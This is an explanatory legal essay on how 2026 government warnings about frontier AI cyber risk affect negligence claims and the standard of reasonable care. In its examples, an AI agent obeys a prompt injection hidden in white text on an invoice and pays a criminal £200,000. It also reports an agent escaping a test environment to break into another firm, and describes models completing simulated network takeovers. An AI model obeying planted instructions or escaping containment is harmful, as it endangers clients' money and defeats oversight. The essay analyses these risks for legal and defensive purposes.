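# Official warnings about AI and the legal standard of reasonable care

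## What negligence law asks, and where an official warning fits

An official warning about artificial intelligence is a public statement by a government body that AI has created a risk or is making an existing one worse. In 2026, cyber security agencies, financial regulators and ministers issued such warnings about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A warning does not itself create a legal duty. But when an injured customer sues, a court has to decide whether the firm took enough care, and a dated public warning may help show what the firm could have foreseen.

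Most such claims fall under negligence, the part of tort law (the law of civil wrongs) that deals with harm caused by carelessness. Judges in the United States, England and Australia developed it case by case from shared origins, and legislatures have since rewritten parts of it. Company directors also owe separate duties, which are based on some of the same ideas.

### The elements of a claim

A claimant, or plaintiff in American usage, has to prove four things: the defendant owed a duty of care, the defendant breached it by falling below the standard of care, the breach caused harm, and the harm is of a kind that courts compensate. Lawyers count these elements differently. Owen (2009), in *Figuring Foreseeability*, counts five by splitting causation in two. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts backed by the Ministry of Justice, published a statement by Lavy,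 Munden and colleagues, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. According to a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, *AI liability*, the taskforce treats the foreseeability of the loss as the fourth element and concludes that existing English law can cope with harm from AI.

In an invented case, an accounting firm gives an AI agent access to its inbox and lets it pay clients' bills. A criminal emails an invoice with an instruction hidden in white text, and the agent follows it, sending the criminal £200,000 of a client's money. The firm owed its client a duty of care, as professionals do. It breached that duty if a reasonable accounting firm would have made a person approve any large payment to a new account. The damage is the lost £200,000, and the breach caused it if that person would have stopped the payment.

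Suppose a national cyber agency had announced six months earlier that text hidden in documents can hijack AI agents. The client's lawyer would want the court to read the announcement. It would help mainly to prove breach, and would not help show that a tired employee would have caught the payment.

### Reasonable care

The standard of care is the level of caution the law requires, usually that of a reasonable person in the defendant's position. It is objective, so a firm that honestly did its best still falls short if a reasonable firm would have taken more care. Gardner writes in *The Many Faces of the Reasonable Person* that, by common account, the reasonable man first appeared in negligence law in 1837. The classic definition soon followed: negligence is failing to do what a reasonable man would do, or doing what he would not.

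Plenty of risky conduct meets this standard. The AI policy group Fathom gives the example of driving at night, which is risky but not negligent, while speeding at night along a winding residential road could well be negligent. The difference comes from weighing the risk against the trouble of avoiding it. Under the *Civil Liability Act 2002* of New South Wales, courts consider how probable the harm was, how serious it was likely to be, how burdensome the precaution would have been and how useful the activity is to society. American lawyers often express this weighing as the Hand formula, which compares the burden of a precaution with the probability of harm multiplied by its size.

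In *Healthcare at Home Limited v The Common Services Agency* (2014), a dispute over a Scottish public contract, Lord Reed explained for the UK Supreme Court that a party cannot prove how the reasonable man would behave by calling witnesses, even reasonable ones, because the reasonable man is a legal standard that the court applies. Evidence can only inform the court about the circumstances. On that reasoning, a government warning is evidence of the circumstances in which a firm acted, and the court must still decide whether the firm acted reasonably. In the United States, a jury normally makes that decision.

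### Foreseeability and knowledge

A risk is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have recognised it before the harm occurred. Courts consider foreseeability under three elements of negligence, which *Foreseeability in Breach, Duty, and Proximate Cause* (Zipursky, 2009) examines in turn.

One element of negligence is duty, which is already settled for familiar relationships. In *Robinson v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire Police* (2018), the UK Supreme Court's examples included drivers and other road users, employers and employees, and doctors and patients. In a new kind of case, English judges reason by analogy from the settled ones. The harm must be foreseeable, the parties must have a close enough relationship, and the duty must be fair, just and reasonable. Most American courts also consider foreseeability when deciding whether a duty exists. The American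 Law Institute, whose Restatements summarise American common law, disapproved of this practice in a 2005 draft because a judge who finds no duty on the ground that the harm was unforeseeable takes the question of foreseeability away from the jury. Owen thinks the Institute was wrong. Where foreseeability counts towards duty, a warning may help a claim reach trial.

At the breach stage, the issue is how likely and how serious the harm looked beforehand. Zipursky points out that the Restatement's phrases "foreseeable likelihood" and "foreseeable severity" exclude hindsight. For the accounting firm, this means what was known on the day the agent paid the invoice, so a warning published the following month does little to help the client's case.

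Foreseeability also limits which losses the defendant must pay for. American lawyers call this limit proximate cause or scope of liability. In the textbook example, a father gives his child a loaded gun and she drops it on someone's foot. Giving her the gun was negligent because she might fire it, but the foot injury did not result from that risk. Suppose, similarly, that the accounting firm negligently fails to screen invoices for hidden text, and its agent pays a genuine invoice twice. The delay for screening would by luck have prevented the error, but a warning about hidden text does not bring that loss within the scope of liability. However, Owen notes the usual rule that only the type of harm has to be foreseeable, not its extent or exactly how it happened. That rule favours a claimant whose strongest evidence is a broad warning.

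Critics have complained for more than a century that a court can describe almost any consequence as foreseeable or unforeseeable. *Foreseeability Conventions*, an article in the *Cardozo Law Review*, starts from this history. If the critics are right, a public document with a known date could settle a dispute about foreseeability that might otherwise go either way.

Either actual or constructive knowledge of a risk satisfies the knowledge requirement in ordinary negligence. Actual knowledge is what the defendant knew. Constructive knowledge is what the law treats the defendant as knowing because a reasonable person would have found it out. The New South Wales Act covers both, defining a foreseeable risk as one of which the person "knew or ought to have known". Prudence sometimes requires people to look for hidden risks, so a firm that never opened the cyber agency's website has no automatic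 defence. The question is whether a reasonable firm of its size and trade would have opened it.

Some statutes do require actual knowledge. Section 45 of the same Act shields roads authorities from claims over roads they failed to repair unless they actually knew of the particular risk. In *Eddy v Goulburn Mulwaree Council* (2022), the parties disagreed about how specific that knowledge had to be, and the New South Wales Court of Appeal sent the case back to the lower court. Under a rule like that, a general warning to the whole economy would probably do very little to prove the required knowledge.

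### What force official documents have

Government documents about AI risk differ a good deal in legal weight.

| Document | What it contains | Legal force by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Binding rule | A command in a statute or regulation, such as a duty to report a data breach within 72 hours | Compulsory. The authorities can penalise a firm that breaks it, and some rules also let injured people sue |
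| Regulatory guidance | A regulator's account of good practice, or of how to comply with a binding rule | Usually none of its own. A firm can often comply by another route, but may have to justify it |
| General warning | A statement that a risk exists or is growing, often with broad advice | None |
| Technical alert | Notice of one named flaw in one product, usually with a fix | Usually none for private firms, though a government may order its own agencies to apply the fix |

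General warnings and technical alerts both count as official warnings. Technical alerts are much more specific, so a firm that runs the product named in one will find it harder to argue that the risk was obscure.

Even a binding rule does not always settle a negligence claim. According to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), American courts often treat the breach of a safety statute as strong or conclusive evidence of negligence if the statute was meant to prevent that sort of harm. They also give heavy weight to a failure to follow industry safety standards. English judges are more reluctant to turn public duties into private ones. In *Robinson*, the UK Supreme Court repeated that a public authority will rarely owe a duty of care merely because a statute exists, if that statute gives individuals no right to sue.

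Courts can disagree about how far an official standard helps to prove negligence. In one Australian case, a ten-year-old boy fell while climbing down from the top bunk of a bunk bed. Mondaq's *Nature of duty of care owed by occupiers of domestic premises* reports that the trial judge treated mandatory Australian Standards, which required guardrails and ladders, as a sign that the risk was "not insignificant", and awarded $853,396. On appeal, in *Shaw v Thomas* (2010), the judges limited that use of the standards, according to vLex's note on the case. A claimant who relies on a non-binding document can hardly expect a court to accept it more readily.

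A document without legal force can still have influence. The taskforce's statement on AI is not law either, but Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* points out that English judges have adopted the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts.

### Who the defendant is

The same warning bears differently on three kinds of defendant. A developer builds and releases an AI model. A deployer uses an AI system in its own work or offers it to customers, as the accounting firm did. The third kind of defendant uses no AI itself, but its customers sue it after someone uses AI to attack it.

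The hard cases for developers involve misuse by someone else. American courts now tend to relieve a developer of liability for a criminal's misuse only if that misuse was unforeseeable. Van der Merwe and colleagues argue that public warnings from AI experts, and the companies' own acknowledgements, make serious misuse look foreseeable. An official warning should have the same effect. Van der Merwe and colleagues concede, however, that some courts have protected gun makers even from claims over foreseeable misuse, and might protect AI developers too.

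The English taskforce is more protective of developers. It thinks a developer of general-purpose AI is unlikely to owe a duty over unforeseeable uses, and that liability for creating a "source of danger" would be rare, much as a knife manufacturer is not liable for stabbings. A&O Shearman doubts the comparison because a misused model could cause much more widespread damage, and it mentions security agencies' concerns about new models. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the taskforce also thinks a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input.

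Deployers are more exposed to liability because they choose the tool and use it. The taskforce considers that skipping due diligence on an AI system, or leaving its outputs without human oversight, is likely to be negligent. Sometimes liability depends little on fault. An NHS trust, for example, could be liable to a patient for a faulty diagnostic tool even if it had taken every reasonable step, so a warning would add little to the patient's claim.

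The attacked firm has the strongest starting position in English law because there is generally no duty to prevent harm by a third party. *Robinson* lists exceptions, including where the defendant has assumed responsibility for protecting the claimant or has special control over the danger. American claimants have an easier claim when the firm held their personal data. Fathom explains that companies holding sensitive data must take reasonable care to protect it, and that negligence claims are often based on missing firewalls or known vulnerabilities that the company ignored. For such a firm, a warning about frontier AI is mainly evidence of how capable attackers have become.

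One incident can involve several of these roles. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *AI liability enters the real world* uses the incident to ask whether the developer, the deployer or some combination should pay when an autonomous system attacks.

### From publication to changed conduct

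A series of events must occur before a warning can cost any of these defendants money and so influence how other firms behave.

1. A government body publishes the warning.
2. The claimant uses it to show what the defendant knew or should have known.
3. The court accepts that a reasonable firm with that knowledge would have taken more care. Knowledge alone is not enough. Under the New South Wales Act the risk must also be "not insignificant", and a reasonable person must have been willing to take the precaution.
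4. The judge admits the document in evidence. At trial this ruling comes before any finding on the level of care, but it depends on what the claimant wants the document to prove.
5. The court finds the defendant liable, which takes proof of causation as well. The taskforce expects trouble here, and Law Gazette reports its concern that "liability gaps" may open up when autonomous systems make the decisions.
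6. Firms change their conduct, out of experience or fear. The incentives are not always tidy. A software company that sends out updates to fix risks may, in the taskforce's view, be more likely to have assumed a duty of care.

The third step is the disputed one. On one view, warnings raise the standard of care. Och (2026) observes in *Negligence & AI* that what was unforeseeable one year "may be deemed foreseeable the next", and a warning fixes the date of that change. On the other view, warnings only restate the standard. Firms always had to take the care that was reasonable in the circumstances, and if attackers now have better tools, the circumstances changed when the attackers got them, whether or not an official wrote about it. In most cases the two views lead to the same verdict. They differ on whether the publication of a warning can, by itself, make a firm's previously adequate precautions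 inadequate.

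## What the official warnings of 2026 say, and to whom

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. British ministers wrote to businesses about it eight days later, and most of the year's other official warnings came between then and the end of August. A warning's strength as evidence that a firm's old precautions had become inadequate depends partly on its wording. A claimant would want a warning that describes the risk that came about and recommends the precaution the defendant left out. The warning would also be more useful if it came from a body with power over the defendant and addressed the defendant directly.

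### The sequence

The technology secretary and the security minister, Kendall and Jarvis (2026), addressed their open letter of 15 April, *AI cyber threats*, to "business leaders". The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority, APRA (2026), which supervises banks, insurers and pension funds, wrote to all of them on 30 April. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission, ASIC (2026), which licenses financial firms and enforces company law, wrote to licensees and directors on 8 May.

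On 21 May the New York Department of Financial Services issued two letters. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NYDFS Issues Guidance on Frontier AI Cyber Risks, Heightened Cyber Threat Environments* (2026) describes one as an advisory on frontier AI and the other as general guidance for periods of heightened threat. On 22 June the heads of six cyber agencies from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, signed a joint call to action, the *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (NSA, 2026).

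Two more Australian documents appeared in August. On 5 August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the government's cyber security authority, published guidance for boards with the Australian Institute of Company Directors, a professional body. On 27 August the two financial regulators, APRA and ASIC, released *Resilience at Frontier AI Speed* (2026), a paper on nine roundtables they had held with more than 380 organisations.

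*Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern' to global financial* (Martin, 2026) reports that Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the world's financial system, warned G20 finance ministers and central bank governors of this risk in a letter of 31 August. The Bank of England and the two main British financial regulators set out non-binding practices on the same problem in November, according to Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (2026).

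Technical guidance and scientific assessments also belong with these warnings. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, CISA (2026), and its Five Eyes partners released technical guidance on AI agents on 1 May. The scientific assessments come from the International AI Safety Report and the UK government's AI Security Institute.

### How specific the risk is

Nearly all the warnings describe the same change in the threat. AI helps attackers find flaws in software and write code to exploit them, and it lets less skilled criminals do both. Defenders therefore have less time to apply patches. Kendall and Jarvis named Mythos, cited government tests of it, and wrote that AI cyber capabilities were doubling every four months instead of every eight. Their letter is precise about the technology, but a shop or an airline could not learn from it which of its own systems were in danger.

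ASIC also said that a weakness that seems unlikely to cause an incident can now more readily combine with others to cause one. The Australian Signals Directorate and the directors' institute made the same point, and suggested that boards ask whether the firm is putting off repairs because a flaw seems minor. A claimant could use these statements against a firm that had left a flaw rated low-severity unfixed for months.

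Those passages concern attackers. APRA's letter is more useful for a deployer whose own AI system causes the loss. APRA examined a group of large banks, insurers and pension trustees in late 2025, and its letter lists the attack paths it observed. They include prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that an AI system reads, and the manipulation of autonomous agents. APRA also found that firms had not adapted their access controls to AI agents.

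The technical guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), gives the most specific account of risk. In one scenario, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only once. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's access and approves payments without setting off an alert. Elsewhere the agencies describe attackers hiding malicious prompts in emails to agents that monitor an inbox. The accounting firm in the earlier example, whose agent obeyed white text in an invoice, would struggle to argue that this risk was obscure after 1 May 2026.

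Scientific assessments measure the risk, but their measurements went out of date quickly. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviewed evidence published before December 2025. It reported that an AI agent had found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software in one competition, and that criminals were already using AI in their operations. But it concluded that fully autonomous attacks "remain limited" because AI systems could not reliably carry out long sequences of steps (TechInformed, *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*).

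The report appeared in February, but in April the UK's AI Security Institute published results that pointed the other way, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The institute had built a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and estimated that it would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. By mid-May a newer version had finished it in six of ten attempts and had completed a second simulation that no model had solved before, according to Shah (2026), *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

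The date of the harm therefore matters a great deal. A firm that suffered an autonomous attack in early March could cite the February report as the best available view that such attacks were still unreliable. By June that argument would be weak. The firm's defences matter too. The simulated network had no active defenders, and Mythos was not penalised for triggering alarms, so the institute would not say whether the model could break into a well-defended system. It did conclude that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. A firm with poor security would be in the situation the institute tested.

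The pace of change is also disputable. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that the institute estimated the doubling time at eight months in November 2025 and 4.7 months by February. The newest models beat even that pace, but it was unclear whether they marked a new trend or a single jump. An expert witness for the defence would probably use this to challenge the ministers' round figure of four months.

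### How specific the precautions are

Patching matters most if attackers are getting faster, but the warnings set no specific deadline for it. APRA wants patching to be "timely" and ASIC wants firms to patch "promptly". The NSA and its partners tell leaders to accelerate it. The Australian Signals Directorate and the directors' institute refer to "defined risk-based timeframes", which each firm defines for itself. ASIC came closest to giving a number when it asked firms to consider the problems that daily patching might cause. If a firm is sued after taking 20 days to install a fix, this wording won't be enough to establish whether that was too long, and both sides will need expert evidence.

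The rest of ASIC's twelve steps are of the same kind. They include protecting critical assets, reviewing who has access to what, rehearsing the response to an incident and managing suppliers. Almost every financial firm could claim to have done something on each. Some of the other documents make more specific requests, so it is easier to check whether a defendant followed them. Kendall and Jarvis asked businesses to obtain Cyber Essentials, a government-backed security certificate, to sign up for the National Cyber Security Centre's free early warning service, and to discuss cyber risk at the next board meeting if they had not done so recently. The ministers added that for most businesses certification is "neither expensive nor difficult", which would help a claimant show that the burden of the precaution was small.

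The agencies' guidance on agents contains the firmest instructions. It says organisations should never give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. It also says a person should approve any high-impact action before the agent takes it, and that the people who design or operate the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Read literally, the limit to low-risk tasks would mean that many existing uses of AI agents do not comply. A defendant would point out that the same document prescribes controls for "high stakes actions", which would make little sense if agents were never to take any. On that reading, a firm that let an agent make payments under close human control would have followed the guidance, though a firm that let it make them unsupervised would not have done so on either reading.

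In its letters, the New York department advised firms to test AI-written code under human oversight before using it, and to review whether their timetables for fixing flaws were still fast enough. In August, APRA and ASIC listed the evidence a prepared firm would have, such as tested backups, maps of its dependence on suppliers and records of crisis exercises. They also said that if a board would be debating key decisions for the first time during an incident, it should treat that as a priority gap.

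The roundtable paper has a weakness as evidence, though, because the regulators attribute much of it, including the list of questions for boards, to the participants. A defendant could call it only a record of a discussion. The claimant could answer that it shows what people in the defendant's own industry thought sensible in mid-2026, which may be stronger evidence than another official opinion.

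Bengio and colleagues made no policy recommendations. The AI Security Institute offered only a short list of basics, such as regular security updates and thorough logging. Both warnings are therefore much better evidence of the risk than of what a firm should have done about it.

### How directly the issuer addressed the defendant

The ministers addressed their open letter to every business in the country rather than to any particular one. Other bodies passed it on to smaller groups. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, wrote to operators of essential services the following week, and the Confederation of British Industry (CBI) told its members about the letter in *Building cyber resilience*. Ofcom and the CBI both described the ministers as setting out "expectations", which is stronger than the ministers' own words, "asking" and "urging", so a careful lawyer would show the court the original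 letter.

The financial regulators wrote to firms they already supervised. ASIC went furthest, asking every recipient to have the letter "tabled and discussed" at its ultimate board and its risk committees, and minutes will normally show whether that happened. New York, which regulates more than 3,000 institutions according to Cybersecurity Dive, wrote to chief information security officers, the executives in charge of a firm's cyber defences. The August paper concerns named meetings with more than 600 attendees. It also mentions industry associations with over 70,000 members between them, but a mortgage broker whose association sent someone is much less directly connected to the warning than a bank that sent its own staff.

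The NSA and its partners addressed their warning to "leaders across industry", including technology vendors. CISA emailed its notice of the agent guidance to subscribers to its advisories. In the guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and the other agencies marked separate parts for those who develop, sell and operate agents, so it is one of the few warnings of the year addressed to developers as well as deployers. Most of the others are aimed at firms that might be attacked. The Financial Stability Board's letter and the International AI Safety Report were written mainly for governments, and a private defendant could fairly say that neither was meant for it.

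### How much authority the issuer has

APRA, ASIC and the New York department can investigate the firms they wrote to and take action against them. The cyber agencies mainly advise private firms, and ministers cannot impose duties on business by letter.

New York's department stated that its guidance "does not establish new legal requirements". Data Protection Report's *NYDFS issues guidance in a heightened cybersecurity environment* (2026) quotes the description of the measures as best practices that may go "beyond the explicit minimum controls" in the state's binding cyber security regulation. APRA told the press that it was not proposing additional requirements "at this stage", but in its letter it threatened stronger supervision and, where appropriate, enforcement against firms that fail to manage AI risks. Nixon, Newcomb and colleagues (2026), in *APRA's AI letter*, describe the letter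 as the regulator's first published set of AI-specific expectations for boards and executives. ASIC included no such disclaimer. It called cyber resilience a core part of licensees' obligations and cited its recent court case against the broker FIIG Securities.

Sidley's *New York Department of Financial Services Issues Coordinated Guidance on Frontier AI* explains how New York's letters can have legal consequences without creating a new rule. The existing regulation requires a firm to update its risk assessment whenever a change in technology materially alters its cyber risk, and to base its security programme on that assessment. The department has now stated that the release of frontier models may materially change cyber risk. A firm that ignores the letter and leaves its assessment unchanged may therefore have broken the existing regulation. Sidley adds that the department has cited earlier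 letters of this kind in its settlements with firms.

The agencies behind the agent guidance attached a disclaimer that readers should not rely on it "in any particular circumstance", and they accept no liability for loss. The disclaimer is meant to protect the agencies from lawsuits by readers, but a defendant will still quote it to argue that guidance the agencies themselves would not vouch for cannot define reasonable care. Bengio and colleagues state that their report does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it, so it is official only in a loose sense.

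| Warning | Risk | Precautions | Addressee | Issuer's power over addressee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues, February | Detailed, but evidence ends in 2025 | None | Policymakers | None |
| Kendall and Jarvis, 15 April | Broad; names one model | Basic, but partly checkable | Every UK business | Slight |
| AI Security Institute, April | Measured in tests | A few basics | Organisations in general | None |
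| APRA, 30 April | Specific; lists attack paths | Fairly specific | All firms it regulates | Strong |
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners, 1 May | Very specific; gives scenarios | Very specific; some flat prohibitions | Developers, vendors and operators of agents | Mostly advisory |
| ASIC, 8 May | Broad; adds chained weaknesses | Twelve general steps | Licensees and directors, through the board | Strong |
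| New York letters, 21 May | Fairly specific | Fairly specific | Security chiefs of regulated firms | Strong; linked to a binding regulation |
| NSA and partners, 22 June | Broad | Five general actions | Leaders across industry | Mostly advisory |
| Australian Signals Directorate and directors' institute, 5 August | Broad; adds chained weaknesses | Fairly specific, ranked by urgency | Boards | Mostly advisory |
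| APRA and ASIC, 27 August | Fairly broad | Lists the evidence a firm should have | Financial firms, over 380 organisations in person | Strong over regulated firms |

APRA's letter comes closest to doing well in every column, but only against a firm that APRA regulates. The guidance on agents is the most detailed, but its issuers can do little more than advise an ordinary company. A claimant would want to use such documents together, with the regulator's letter to show that the firm had to take the subject seriously and the technical guidance to show what that involved. APRA and ASIC have made this easier by referring firms to the Australian Signals Directorate's advice, and the August paper lists the agent guidance by name.

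### A changed risk and unchanged precautions

Several of the warnings contain a sentence that each side in a lawsuit would want to quote. Kendall and Jarvis wrote that businesses should take "the same cyber hygiene measures recommended for traditional cyber threats". ASIC wrote of its twelve steps, "These are not new expectations". The NSA and its partners wrote that their recommended actions are "not new, but are now urgent". But the same people also described a transformation. ASIC called frontier models "a step-change in capability", and the agency heads thought the timeline for the change was "not years, it is months".

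Suppose that since 2023 an Australian insurer has installed security patches within 30 days of their release. In July 2026, criminals use AI to exploit a flaw 12 days after the fix came out. They steal customers' medical records, and the customers sue.

Their lawyer would say that patching is an ordinary precaution. The insurer cannot claim that patching was unusual or that it needed time to learn about it, because ASIC itself said patching was nothing new. Delay had become more dangerous, however, and ASIC had told the insurer so two months earlier.

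The insurer would quote the same letter and argue that it had done what officials recommended and was unlucky. If the expectations were not new, and 30 days had met them in 2025, it is hard to see why 30 days failed to meet them in July. No regulator had given a shorter figure. ASIC had also said that it was not calling for "panic or reactive overreach", and that cyber risk management should be proportionate to the business. The ministers in London accepted that "not all incidents can be prevented", and the Five Eyes agencies wrote that breaches will occur.

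The customers have the stronger argument, because "not new" describes the kind of measure, not how fast or how well a firm must carry it out. The agencies did ask for change on speed. APRA found that firms' timetables for patching did not consistently match the faster threat. The NSA and its partners told leaders to reassess "long-standing trade-offs", and the New York department asked firms to review their timetables. A 30-day rule that nobody at the insurer had looked at since 2023 is the sort of practice they meant. If the insurer had reconsidered the rule in May and kept it for stated reasons, such as the risk that hasty patches would crash its claims system, the "not new" sentence would help it much more.

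The sentence is most damaging to a firm that never had basic protections such as tested backups and control over who could log in. That firm cannot say the warning came too late for it to act, since the issuers' position is that it should have acted already. Its opponent may hardly need the warning and could win by relying on older guidance.

The "nothing new" defence is weaker where the firm's own AI caused the harm. APRA criticised firms for treating AI risk as "just another technology", and asked for things that few firms would have had a few years earlier, such as an inventory of their AI tools and controls over autonomous agents. A firm could still argue that the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise managing AI within existing security frameworks, and that many of their controls apply the old principle that no user should have more access than the job requires. But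 a firm that had applied this principle only to its human staff would not have followed their advice.

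## How a warning proves what a defendant should have known

A warning counts against a firm only if the court can treat the firm as having known what was in it. The claimant must show that the warning predates the harm, which is usually easy to prove, and that someone at the firm read it or a reasonable firm in the same position would have. It must also have been clear to a reader that the warning applied to the firm's own activities, and the firm must have had time to act on it. Courts have dealt with these problems most often in claims by workers whose jobs gradually deafened or poisoned them.

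### The American and Australian tests

The Restatement (Second) of Torts, which American courts still cite, distinguishes two kinds of knowledge in section 12. A person has "reason to know" a fact if he already has information from which a reasonable person would infer it. He "should know" a fact if a reasonable person, taking the care he owes to others, would have found it out. CLM stresses in *Unfair Standard?* that under "reason to know," a jury may not consider what the defendant could have discovered.

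If a security manager opened the cyber agency's email about AI agents, the firm had reason to know of the danger. If the email went to a junk folder and nobody read it, the claimant must argue that the firm should have known. Ordinary negligence allows that argument, but some rules do not. Section 388, for example, requires a supplier of goods to warn users of a danger only if the supplier knows or has reason to know of it. A claimant using that rule against an AI developer would need evidence that the developer had received the warning or had similar information of its own. The claimant would also have to persuade the court to treat software as goods.

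Under section 289, a person must recognise any risk that a reasonable person would recognise with ordinary attention, memory, knowledge and judgment, and must also use any extra knowledge they have. Section 290 sets a minimum by requiring everyone to know what is common knowledge in the community at the time about how people and things behave, along with the laws and customs likely to affect what others do. By the summer of 2026, it was probably common knowledge among business owners that AI helps hackers. Far fewer would have heard that hidden text in a document can take over an AI agent, so for that risk a claimant would have to show what a reasonable firm using agents would have looked up.

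The leading Australian case is the High Court's *Wyong Shire Council v Shirt* (1980). According to lawlife, a water-skier took signs reading "deep water" to mean that the lake in front of them was deep and safe for a beginner. An accident left him quadriplegic, and he sued the council and the ski club. A jury found for him, and four of the five High Court judges thought a reasonable person might have found the sign ambiguous. Mason J asked whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have foreseen a risk of injury, and then what that person would have done about it. He set a very low threshold for foresight. A risk that is "not far-fetched or fanciful" is foreseeable, even if it is extremely unlikely to occur.

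State legislatures later raised the threshold. The phrase "not insignificant" in the New South Wales Act comes from that reform, and Victoria's Wrongs Act provides that insignificant risks include, but are not limited to, far-fetched or fanciful ones. The threshold is still low enough that a claimant hardly needs an official warning to show that an AI agent might misuse its access. The warning is more useful on Mason J's other point, that the reasonable response depends on how probable and how serious the harm is. An agency that describes attacks it has seen supplies evidence of both.

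### The date of knowledge

In the industrial disease cases, English judges had to pick a year. A man might have worked in the same noise from 1935 to 1975, and his employer was negligent only for the part of that time when it should have known better. Lawyers call the start of that part the employer's date of knowledge. (The phrase has another use. In the deafness claim that Crown Office Chambers' *Date of knowledge under s.14 Limitation Act 1980* (2012) describes, it means the date when the claimant knew enough to sue, which starts the time limit.)

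The best-known statement that courts must not use hindsight comes from a hospital case. On 13 October 1947, spinal anaesthetics given for minor operations left two men in Chesterfield paralysed from the waist down. The hospital kept its glass ampoules of anaesthetic in phenol, a disinfectant, to prevent infection, and phenol had seeped in through cracks too fine to see. The anaesthetist, Dr Graham, knew that phenol in the spine was dangerous and had inspected each ampoule for cracks, but he did not know that cracks could be invisible. A professor's textbook first drew the British profession's attention to invisible cracks in 1951. In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), the Court of Appeal held that Dr Graham had not been negligent. "We must not look at the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles," said Denning LJ. A claimant injured before a warning came out can still win, but only by proving from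 other evidence that people in the defendant's position already knew of the danger.

In *Stokes v Guest, Keen and Nettlefold* (1968), an employer knew of a risk and did too little. Mineral oil had soaked a worker's clothes every day for years, and he died of cancer of the scrotum. A Home Office inquiry had reported in 1926 that some mineral oils could cause cancer, as a peer reminded the House of Lords (Hansard, 1969). The factory doctor had not arranged six-monthly examinations for the men at risk, and he had worried that talk of cancer would frighten them.

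Swanwick J found the employer negligent. His test is still the standard one, and both sides accepted it in *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited* (2011), a later UK Supreme Court case about deafness. Under the test, a court considers what a reasonable and prudent employer would do given what it knows or ought to know. Such an employer may follow a general practice that has long worked without mishap, unless common sense or newer knowledge shows that the practice is clearly bad. Where knowledge is developing, the employer must "keep reasonably abreast of it and not be too slow to apply it".

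In *Thompson v Smiths Shiprepairers (North Shields) Ltd* (1984), a government publication fixed the date from which employers were liable for their workers' hearing loss. The claimants were fitters and labourers from shipyards in north-east England, some of whom had started in the 1930s. People had known for more than a century that loud noise causes deafness, so the publication did not reveal the danger. But employers had regarded deafness as an unavoidable part of the job, and Mustill J thought they were not liable while that view was reasonable. He considered several dates for when it stopped being reasonable, and rejected the years around the Second World War as far too early. He also thought 1951, when an ear plug called the V-51R went on sale in Britain with little publicity, was too early, and that 1973 was too late.

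He settled on 1963, when the Ministry of Labour published *Noise and the Worker*, a booklet that alerted employers to the need to protect workers from excessive noise. After that, he wrote, "there was no excuse for ignorance". The men could recover damages only for the hearing they had lost since then, as legalguide.ie explains.

Besides the booklet, Mustill J relied on the fact that ear muffs and protective wool were available, so there was "no lack of a remedy". A claimant with an official warning about an AI risk that nobody yet knows how to control could use the warning as evidence that the defendant should have known of the risk but, unlike the shipyard workers, could not point to an available remedy.

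An employer's date of knowledge can be later than the year of publication. The solicitor Walton reported in 1997 on another deafness claim in which the judge, after hearing experts, set the defendant's date at 1972, nine years after the booklet was published.

### Who has to read it

Courts do not expect every firm to have read everything on a cyber agency's website. When Dr Graham gave his injections, some hospitals were already dyeing the phenol a deep colour so that a leak would show, and American publications had mentioned colouring. The judges in *Roe* still did not blame him for not having heard of it. The only British paper on the method that anyone could trace did not mention deep dye, and he was entitled to rely to some extent on the senior colleague who had introduced the method. Mustill J similarly said in *Thompson* that an employer must keep up to date, but that a court should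 be slow to blame it for not looking for facts that are not obvious when no one else in its trade is looking for them.

A bank would struggle to make this argument in 2026, because its regulator wrote to it directly and it employs people to deal with such letters. The claimant's lawyers would first look for evidence of actual knowledge in emails and board minutes. If the letter never got past a junior employee, that would probably not help the bank. A Minnesota statute on trusts, reproduced in PocketLaw's *Knowledge*, treats an organisation as knowing whatever reached the employee responsible for the matter, or would have reached that employee if the organisation had been reasonably diligent. The statute covers only trusts, but a judge could easily apply the same reasoning to a security warning.

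A medical clinic reads guidance from its health regulator and professional bodies, but perhaps nothing from a cyber agency. That may excuse it for missing news of an attack on ordinary office software. The excuse is much weaker if the clinic has chosen to connect an AI agent to its patient records, because a careful clinic would learn about such a tool, or ask someone who knew about it, before using it.

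A shop with three employees has the best excuse for not having read the warnings. Even the peer who opened the 1969 debate, who wanted all employers to do far more, accepted that small factories could not do as much as big ones. But the British ministers addressed their letter of April 2026 to every business and recommended only basic measures. A shop that never updated its payment software would struggle to argue that only specialists could have known about the danger.

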